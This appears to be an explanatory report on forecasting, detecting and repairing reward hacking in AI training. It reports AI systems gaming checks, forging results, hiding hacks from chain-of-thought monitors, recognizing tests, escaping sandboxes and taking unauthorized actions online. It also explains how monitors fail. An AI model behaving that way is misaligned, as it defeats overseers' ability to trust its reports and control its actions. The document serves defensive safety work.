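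A developer could try to forecast the average harm directly, as researchers do when they fit curves to gold reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition under which a small average error is harmless. If the proxy's average score is within ε of the true value for every policy that training could produce, the policy with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one by at most ε each. But the developer usually knows the error only for policies she has tested, and optimization may lead to others with much larger errors. The guarantee also doesn't establish safety if the supposed true value leaves out severe outcomes, for example because a gold reward model scores a wiped database like any other wrong answer.

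Aggregate forecasts work best when each failure does little harm and the developer can correct the model before many failures accumulate. Buhl and colleagues model this setting mathematically, with ρ as the largest loss any one decision can cause and k as the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. With a perfect training objective, the developer can keep the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to roughly ρk√T. For a million decisions, this is about 1,000ρk, or ρk/1,000 per decision.

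A low average is acceptable if ρ is a few minutes of a programmer's time, but not if ρ is a ruined power grid, because the bound on the total keeps growing. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore sets a stricter goal for agents that could cause a catastrophe. Their total expected shortfall relative to a mentor, not just the average, must shrink toward zero as the number of decisions grows.

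Minor failures can also add up to a serious one. Buhl and colleagues assume that an agent might coordinate its errors to do as much harm as possible, so they ask how many bad actions it would need to cause an unacceptable outcome. If developers reset an agent's environment after 10,000 actions, and 0.1% of those actions are bad, they have to show that ten coordinated bad actions can't do serious damage.

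Aggregate forecasts can also support what *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls a comparative argument, in which a developer infers that a system is safe from evidence that it is no worse than a baseline. For example, the developer could use replayed conversations to argue that a new model will lie about its tools no more often than the old one. But a lower overall failure rate wouldn't show that the new model is safer, because the new model might pad its answers less often but delete databases more often.

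### What software testing can show

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. Their reliability growth models forecast how often a program will fail, but don't identify the bugs responsible. Testers run the program until it fails, fix the cause, and run it again. The model uses the times between failures to estimate the average time the program will now run before failing again.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give an example from the testing of a command and control system:

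| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The frequent bugs turn up early, and the remaining ones are rarer and individually matter less, as with exploits that differ in difficulty. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time.

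Littlewood and Strigini found that these models often give accurate forecasts for modest reliability targets, as long as the tests resemble real use. Civil aviation has a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. Suppose a program runs for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester had considered every failure rate λ equally plausible beforehand. Her belief about λ after the test has density t₀e^(−λt₀), and a program with failure rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). The overall chance that it survives is therefore

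∫ t₀ e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. Testers can run many copies at once, but the gap is too large for that to help much.

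Starting with more confidence in the program would allow a stronger conclusion, but that confidence would need evidence too. Past success is weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it at the start, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%. Anthropic cites experience with its earlier models as one of four grounds for believing that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely. By this formula, that experience alone seems insufficient to support the claim. The formula may even overstate the chance of success, because it assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones.

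Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then, engineers could run very long tests cheaply on simulated hardware, so the size of the test mattered less than whether the simulation was realistic and the checks caught every failure. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness, since the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence the decision requires, correcting readers who thought they had set a fixed limit.

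A later method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires an assessor to state only the prior beliefs she can defend, not a complete set. It then uses the most pessimistic result from all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

For example, suppose she is 90% sure that a program can never fail in a certain way, and has no opinion about the failure rate if it can. It then passes 10,000 independent tests. In the worst case, it has a 97% chance of passing another 10,000, compared with 50% if she had started with no opinion. The worst case is a failure rate of about 1 in 14,000, which is low enough that the program could plausibly pass the first 10,000 tests but high enough that it could plausibly fail in the next 10,000. For the next million runs, however, the worst-case chance of no failure is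 only 90.5%, barely above her original 90%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend this approach in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends it by dropping the assumption that tests are independent. This would be useful for language models because a model that fails on one prompt may well fail on similar ones. The paper also cites applications to autonomous vehicles. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* instead uses Assurance 2.0 and assigns probabilities to the lowest-level claims in the argument.

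The worked example depends on the assessor's 90% confidence that failure is impossible. She might justify that for a few lines of code that shut down a reactor, or for a computer with no network connection. It would be much harder to justify for a language model, which gives almost every possible response at least a tiny probability.

### Stopping optimization early

One response to these limits is to optimize only lightly and rely on the aggregate forecast. Buhl and colleagues' safety case comes close to this because it rests on a bounded error rate, but they make the bound sufficient by restricting what the agent can do, not by stopping its training early.

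The best argument for early stopping is that light optimization can't make very rare behavior common. In best-of-n, if the starting policy produces some exploit with probability q, the selected response can contain it only if at least one of the n samples does, so the probability that it does is at most nq. Keeping the best of 100 responses could turn a one-in-a-billion exploit into a one-in-ten-million exploit at worst. A developer with years of experience with the starting policy could therefore use much of that experience to predict how the optimized policy will behave. Stopping early might not lose much quality either, since gold-reward curves can be very flat near the peak.

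This guarantee doesn't extend to reinforcement learning. A developer who stops at a KL divergence of 1 nat can't rule out that the same one-in-a-billion exploit now appears in almost 6% of responses. Best-of-100 has a larger divergence, 3.6 nats, but can't make any response more than 100 times as likely. A short reinforcement learning run would probably never sample such a rare exploit, so it might be safe in practice. But the developer would be relying on an estimate of the exploit's exposure, which a curve of gold reward against divergence doesn't provide.

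### Finding exploits and closing them

Others put more weight on finding and removing exploits. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines include cleaning up training data, penalizing models that hack their environments, and repeatedly attacking sandboxes to find and close gaps. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the 0.1% of a benchmark a model fails is more informative than the 99.9% it passes, because a safety claim has to rule those failures out.

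This view is most persuasive when exploits differ greatly in severity. Wang and colleagues' survey describes overoptimization as the combined result of more specific kinds of exploitation. A developer who knows only the total amount of exploitation can't tell whether it includes wiped databases. Once she knows that the agent may wipe databases, she can estimate the damage, remove the agent's permission to delete data, and test whether the fix works. Safety engineers in other industries also begin by identifying hazards.

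But she can't know when the list is complete. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can cover a general-purpose model, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. Navaie's proposed code of research practice therefore aims to make safety claims easier to check, not to certify any model as safe.

Fixes can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini describe large programs that reached a stage where another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. In AI training, blocking one exploit can lead to another, as Lyu and colleagues saw when they masked a winning pattern. If the developer in the example stopped the padding, she would remove 99.95% of the exploits but only 2% of the cost, and she might increase the cost if the agent wiped databases instead.

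### Limiting what any exploit could do

A developer can also try to ensure that no exploit could do much damage. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as a way to avoid needing ultra-reliable software. When they wrote, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection systems. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes on virtual machines, inside a network cut off from the outside. In the AISI sketch, the developer also resets the agent's data center after each period of work.

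With this approach, she doesn't have to predict the exploit. If the agent can't delete the only copy of a database, it doesn't matter which flaw in the reward would have led it to try. Her aggregate forecast also becomes more useful, because she can multiply the failure rate by the most harm a single failure could do.

However, she now has to show that the barriers will hold. Suppose the agent attempts something severe in one session out of 10,000, and the barrier lets one attempt in 10,000 through. If these events are independent, severe harm occurs in one session out of 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming independence. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. A capable agent could also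 attempt severe actions only after it has found a way through the barrier. Every attempt would then succeed, and severe harm would occur in one session out of 10,000.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, showed that this concern is realistic. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape. In its report, Anthropic rates its safeguards as likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from pervasive, unknown misalignment.

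Limits also make a model less useful. A coding agent that can't change files is safe but can't do much work. OpenAI depends heavily on sandboxing during training, then relies more on alignment and other controls as the model gains access to real systems. After a public release, some harm may come from what people do with the model's answers, which a reset can't undo.

Limiting the consequences of exploits is the best available basis for claiming that no severe event will occur. Developers can test a barrier by attacking it before they train the model it will contain, but they can't search directly for an exploit that nobody has imagined. Known exploits can help them decide which barriers to build, and aggregate forecasts can help them estimate how often the model will run into those barriers.

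### Reviewing a case that cites a scaling curve

Suppose a safety case includes a curve on which the gold reward peaks at 20 nats, and the developer argues that the model is safe to release because she will stop training at 10. A reviewer should first ask which harm this argument is meant to rule out. The curve might justify a claim that the average answer will improve. If the harm is severe, the reviewer should ask how large a loss a single response, or a coordinated series of responses, could cause, and what would prevent a larger one.

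The next thing to check is whether the developer fit the curve to runs with the same optimization method, reward model and kind of prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against fitting a single universal law to incompatible experiments. Another thing to check is whether she predicted the gold reward at 10 nats before measuring it or chose the formula afterward. If she has no measurements near 10 nats, Gao and colleagues' warning that their trends might break applies more strongly.

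The reviewer should also ask whether anyone outside the company has checked the result. Navaie examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, a British parliamentary committee listed independent verification of safety claims and pre-release safety evidence among the regulatory gaps (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026).

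The developer may also have optimized against her own evidence. If she keeps adjusting the training until the gold reward looks good, the gold reward becomes a second proxy. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on the risk of "Goodharting" in training. A reviewer can ask how many times the developer consulted the gold scores and whether she held back some prompts until the end.

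The case should also state the conditions under which the curve applies. Safety engineers define the boundary of a system and the environment in which they claim it is safe (Long, 2026, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*). Long doubts that this works well for advanced AI, but it is still useful to require it of a forecast. The curve's conditions include the range of divergence and the types of prompt and tool. Giving the model access to a customer database would take it outside those conditions even if its parameters stayed the same.

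Finally, the reviewer should ask which changes would invalidate the forecast, and the developer should commit to an answer in advance. A new reward model, optimization algorithm or training environment can change the shape of the curve, so the curve would need to be tested again. A new policy size also calls for retesting, since Gao and colleagues tried only two. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites conflicting results on whether larger models are safer. In one study, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In another, backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a trigger) survived safety training best in the largest models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

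New incidents can invalidate a safety case even when the model hasn't changed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic published its August report before reviewing the transcripts of an AISI cybersecurity incident involving one of the models, Mythos 5. A reviewer would want to know whether the report's claims still held after Anthropic had read the transcripts.

Small updates are harder to judge. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after fixing a bug, an engineer can rely on the program's earlier record only if she is confident the fix introduced no new fault. It is hard to be that confident after retraining a policy, so a million clean responses from the old version shouldn't count as a million from the new one. The developer can check whether the old curve still predicts the gold reward early in the new run. If it does, she can use it again for claims about average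 quality. For claims about severe events, she has to retest the barriers with the new model, because it may be able to get past barriers that stopped the old one.

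## How to monitor for exploits that nobody foresaw

Barriers limit what an exploit can do, but the developer still needs to know when her policy has found one. During training, she can compare the gold score with its forecast, run detectors for the exploits on her list, and read some of the highest-scoring responses to look for exploits that aren't on it. She adds whatever she finds to the list and updates her estimates.

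### Comparing the gold score with its forecast

The developer can run this check without a list of possible exploits. At regular checkpoints, she has the policy answer held-out prompts and compares the gap between proxy and gold scores with her forecast. The forecast gap is the measured proxy score minus the predicted gold score, so the actual gap exceeds the forecast by exactly as much as the gold score falls below its predicted curve.

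She has to decide how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and she scores 1,000 responses per checkpoint, the average has a standard error of about 0.032. With an alarm at two standard errors, a run with 30 checkpoints has a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. At three standard errors, or 0.095, the chance is about 4%.

With the stricter threshold and a perfect forecast, an exploit that lowers the gold score by 2 points per response will typically set off the alarm once it appears in 4.7% of responses. If the curve has a standard error of 0.05, the exploit has to reach 8.9% of responses, or 7.5% even with unlimited gold scores. The check can catch a common exploit that nobody foresaw, but it will miss a rare one, however severe. It will also miss an exploit that inflates the gold score, so a gold score far above the curve is also worth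 investigating.

Thirty checkpoints need 30,000 gold scores, and the work involved depends on where the scores come from. Running a complete set of unit tests on every response takes little compute, but people who spent five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours. Checking less often saves money but could miss the start of an exploit, since hacking can spread within 20 steps, as it did in the coding runs of Beigi and colleagues.

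A success rate that rises too fast can also be a sign of an exploit. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 math conjectures. According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. One agent then found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs, and others learned of it through a shared library. The agents got through the remaining problems in the next 27 minutes.

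That is 34 problems at twice the earlier pace, even though the easiest had presumably been solved first. Someone with a forecast of the solving rate would have known something was wrong without having thought of the flaw.

The alarm doesn't identify the exploit, and sometimes a wrong forecast sets it off when there is no exploit. The developer should pause the run, save the checkpoint, and read the responses whose proxy reward has risen most since the last normal checkpoint.

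### Running detectors for known exploits

Detectors can find exploits that are too rare to noticeably change the average. The most reliable ones check for a shortcut that the developer planted. In Roth and colleagues' text games, for example, a program recorded every time an agent opened the hidden solution file. Such a detector takes few resources to run and requires no judgment about what the agent intended.

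But each detector catches only the exploit it was built to detect. GPT-5.4-mini never opened the hidden solution file, yet it exploited planted bugs in 40% of trials. A developer who had only the file detector would have found no exploits.

Published hack rates have the same limitation. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a 25-scenario benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies had rates above 10%. These figures are useful for comparing models on those scenarios, but they don't cover other exploits. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 hacks in 10,000 similar opportunities.

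Many exploits are hard to recognize with a simple program, so developers also have a language model read the policy's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) notes that models often state plainly that they intend to cheat. The underlying paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The monitor can be a weaker model than the one it monitors. Monitoring the reasoning works only while the policy keeps writing down what it is doing.

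### When the count falls but the hacking doesn't

A detector's count is the true number of hacks multiplied by the share it catches. If the true rate rises from 2% to 3% while the share caught falls from 90% to 50%, the counted rate drops from 1.8% to 1.5%. This can happen when an exploit changes form, for example when a policy stops mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

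Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, while solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

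If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start, the figures work out as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Hacking increased, and four times as much of it went unmentioned in the reasoning. Yet a monitor that caught every hack the reasoning did mention would have recorded a 10% improvement, and a search for hacking-related words would have shown a larger one.

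Baker and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that penalizing such thoughts leads models to hide their intent while most of the misbehavior continues. The mistake is easy to make. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

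Google now avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, according to a passage from its report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It uses what they find to repair training environments instead. This is sensible because penalizing a model's reasoning mainly removes the evidence of a hack, which the environment keeps rewarding until it is repaired.

Leaving the reasoning unpenalized may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring, though. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* explains that a penalty on the final answer can change the reasoning too. Harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training can reinforce both.

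In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions with hints that pointed to a wrong but rewarded answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses followed such a hint without admitting it. Teaching the model to acknowledge the hints before reinforcement learning reduced this to 6%. This method makes hacks easier to detect rather than preventing them. When the researchers instead tried to train the model beforehand to resist the hints, 99% of responses were undetected hacks.

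The developer therefore needs to keep measuring what share of hacks her monitor catches. Planted exploits help because a program records each use. If the policy uses planted shortcuts 200 times and the monitor that reads its reasoning flags 150 of those uses, the monitor catches 75%. If it flags 80 of 200 at a later checkpoint, the share has fallen to 40%, and she should not treat a drop in flagged hacks as progress.

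For natural exploits, she can estimate the total number of hacks by comparing two detectors that use different evidence, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one detector reads the reasoning and flags 60 hacks, another watches actions and flags 50, and 30 hacks appear on both lists. The reasoning detector caught 30 of the other's 50, or 60%, so its 60 hacks suggest a total of about 100. If the reasoning detector later flags 24 hacks, the action detector flags 60, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total rises by 20% to 24 × 60 / 12 = 120, although the reasoning detector's count has fallen by 60%.

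This calculation assumes that the two detectors miss hacks independently. Hacks that are hard to see in the reasoning may also be hard to see in the actions, in which case the estimated total will be too low. Both detectors may also miss exploits that aren't on the list.

### Reading the best-scoring responses

To find exploits that nobody foresaw, someone has to read responses without knowing what to look for. Exploits earn reward, so the highest-scoring responses are a good place to start. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of all responses, always among the top 5% by proxy reward, a reviewer who reads 200 random responses has an 18% chance of seeing it, compared with 98% if she reads 200 random responses from the top 5%.

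When the reward is only pass or fail, the reviewer can't select the top 5% of responses, but can read passing responses to problems that the starting policy almost never solved. Honest solutions are rare on those problems, which are where Lyu and colleagues saw exploits take over.

Some exploits will still go unnoticed. A harmful side effect, such as deleting a file that the tests never check, may earn no extra reward, so the sample should include some ordinary responses too. The reviewer also has to understand the responses, and OpenAI considers it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

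Reading responses takes more time than any other part of the plan. At ten minutes per response, reading 200 responses takes 33 hours, and doing this at 30 checkpoints takes 1,000 hours. A language model can read far more, but Roth and colleagues warn that such evaluators can be unreliable and costly. One compromise is for a model to explain how each response earned its reward and for people to read the responses it can't explain. People should also read some of the responses the model approved, to see what it misses.

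The policy's own reports can also help. In the DeepMind experiment, 9% of the agents deliberately exploited the flaw, and another 5% gave in after first holding back. Infobae reports that 62% never noticed it. The other 24% refused to use it, and some complained through channels the researchers had provided. But according to Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos*, nobody was watching the complaints channel continuously, and the agents could not remove the false solutions.

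Reading those complaints would have taken almost no effort and would have revealed an exploit that the checker could not detect. But a developer can't count on such reports, because most of the agents didn't notice the exploit, and a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw may not report it.

### Looking inside the model

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can also use it to choose which responses to read. Many such methods learn from examples of hacking, so they may not recognize a new exploit. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by looking for signs that a task is going badly, which often happens before a model cheats.

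The researchers had three open models write short stories about 50 everyday tasks, some going well and some going badly. The stories contained no hacking and avoided emotional words. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity over the two sets of stories and subtracted one average from the other. They call the resulting direction in the model's internal space "task badness". They could then measure how far the model's activity pointed in that direction at each turn of a new task.

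The main experiment used coding tasks with contradictory tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the total size of the activity over the ten turns before the model first tampered with the tests, but barely changed in runs without cheating. The two kinds of run separated about five turns before the tampering, which might leave time to stop a run.

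No fixed level of task badness worked as an alarm, because 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise in task badness within a run was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.77. This means that a randomly chosen run with cheating will show a larger rise than a randomly chosen run without it 77% of the time.

A signal of that quality is better for choosing which runs to read than for stopping runs automatically. If the measurements for honest and cheating runs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 10% of honest runs will catch about 41% of cheating ones. With 100 cheating runs among 10,000, the developer would get about 41 correct alarms and 990 false ones. About 4% of the flagged runs would contain cheating, compared with 1% of all runs, so reviewers would find about four times as many cheating runs per hour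 as they would by reading runs at random.

The method worked better in some models than in others. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, task badness rose before cheating on the coding tasks but not on a set of business assignments, where in most cheating runs the model opened a competitor's file after at most one rejection. The method would probably also miss exploits that a model uses without struggling first, such as padding its answers.

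Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also changed Qwen's internal activity directly. On one task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced this to 39%, and subtracting twice as much reduced it to zero. But with the larger change, in 13 of 20 episodes the model repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed, so a developer who counted only cheating would have thought the problem was solved.

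Other methods are meant to turn internal activity into words. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes J-lens, a technique Anthropic published in July 2026 that identifies concepts that may influence what a model says later. When researchers asked one model to improve a system's performance figures, it forged the results file, and at that moment J-lens showed concepts such as "manipulation" and "realistic". A reviewer could follow up on those words without having thought of forged files beforehand. However, a few striking cases can't show how often the same words would appear during honest work.

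Anthropic has also trained a pair of models to describe internal activity in plain English. One writes a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the original activity from it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, these descriptions suggested Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized more than 5% of the test situations as tests. In most of those evaluations, it almost never said so in its reasoning. The descriptions are plausible, but they are better treated as leads than as proof, because training rewards them for helping with reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that they are true.

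### Adding to the list

When reviewers find a new exploit, the developer writes a detector for it and runs the detector on old responses as well as new ones. This shows when the exploit began and whether earlier models used it. It only works if the developer has kept the old responses. Short answers take little storage, but long agent sessions take more and may contain private data.

Running the new detector on old responses also keeps the counts comparable. Suppose 20 detectors find hacks in 1.0% of responses at step 100. The developer then adds another detector, and together the 21 detectors find hacks in 1.3% of responses at step 200, which looks like an increase. If the new detector also finds hacks in another 0.5% of the responses from step 100, the rate at that step was 1.5%, and hacking has declined.

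She then updates her forecasts. She adds the new exploit to the Good–Turing estimate, and she can measure its exposure to see whether it is likely to spread. If she repairs the reward, she needs to repeat the exposure audit. She also has to check whether the gold measure penalized the new exploit. If it didn't, she has to refit the forecast curve, because it was based on flawed measurements.

The list of known exploits will always lag behind new ones, as it did with calculator hacking. A longer list still helps because exploits often return, and detecting a known one takes much less work than discovering it again.

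### Whether repairs can keep up

Slow detection can cause problems even when each incident is minor. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it called the impact minimal. But Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

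The delay would matter just as much for an exploit, though it isn't clear that a flawed reward caused the false tip. If a model runs a million sessions a day and misbehaves in one in 100,000, it misbehaves ten times a day. A developer who takes two months to notice will have about 600 cases, compared with ten if she notices within a day.

Some checks therefore have to work while the model is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds to several incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems or took other actions online without authorization during security tests. The company has since introduced a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or reach the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier like this can catch an unlisted exploit if the exploit leads to one of the actions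 it covers, but it would not detect a model faking its test results.

Repairs can take much longer than detection. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports, from the same statement, that in February 2026 Anthropic found signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its production training environments for about a month to review them. It found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

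To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of sandboxes, attack internal and outside systems, and change its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did this to a comparable degree. A normal training run mixes flawed environments with sound ones, so its effects would probably be weaker. But developers still have a reason to fix even flaws that seem harmless, because the habits a model learns from them may carry over to more dangerous situations.

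The summer's incidents led to another interruption, in which Anthropic stopped training in high-risk environments for several weeks (*Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей*, 2026). Some of these environments were still out of use at the end of August, pending a manual review or a classifier update. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

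These repairs were very slow compared with the 27 minutes in which a flaw spread among DeepMind's agents. The comparison is rough, because one agent's discovery spread through a shared library, while Anthropic was reviewing a whole collection of environments. Still, a developer can easily find flaws faster than she can fix them. If 100 of her environments are flawed and her team repairs five a week, the work will take 20 weeks if no more flawed environments turn up, or 50 if three more turn up each week.

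She can remove all 100 flawed environments from training at once. She loses a tenth of her training tasks, but the policy stops learning from those flaws. She can then return each environment after repairing and retesting it. If new flaws appear faster than her team can repair them, removing environments will no longer be enough, and she should pause training. Pausing will be easier if she has decided beforehand how large a backlog she will accept.
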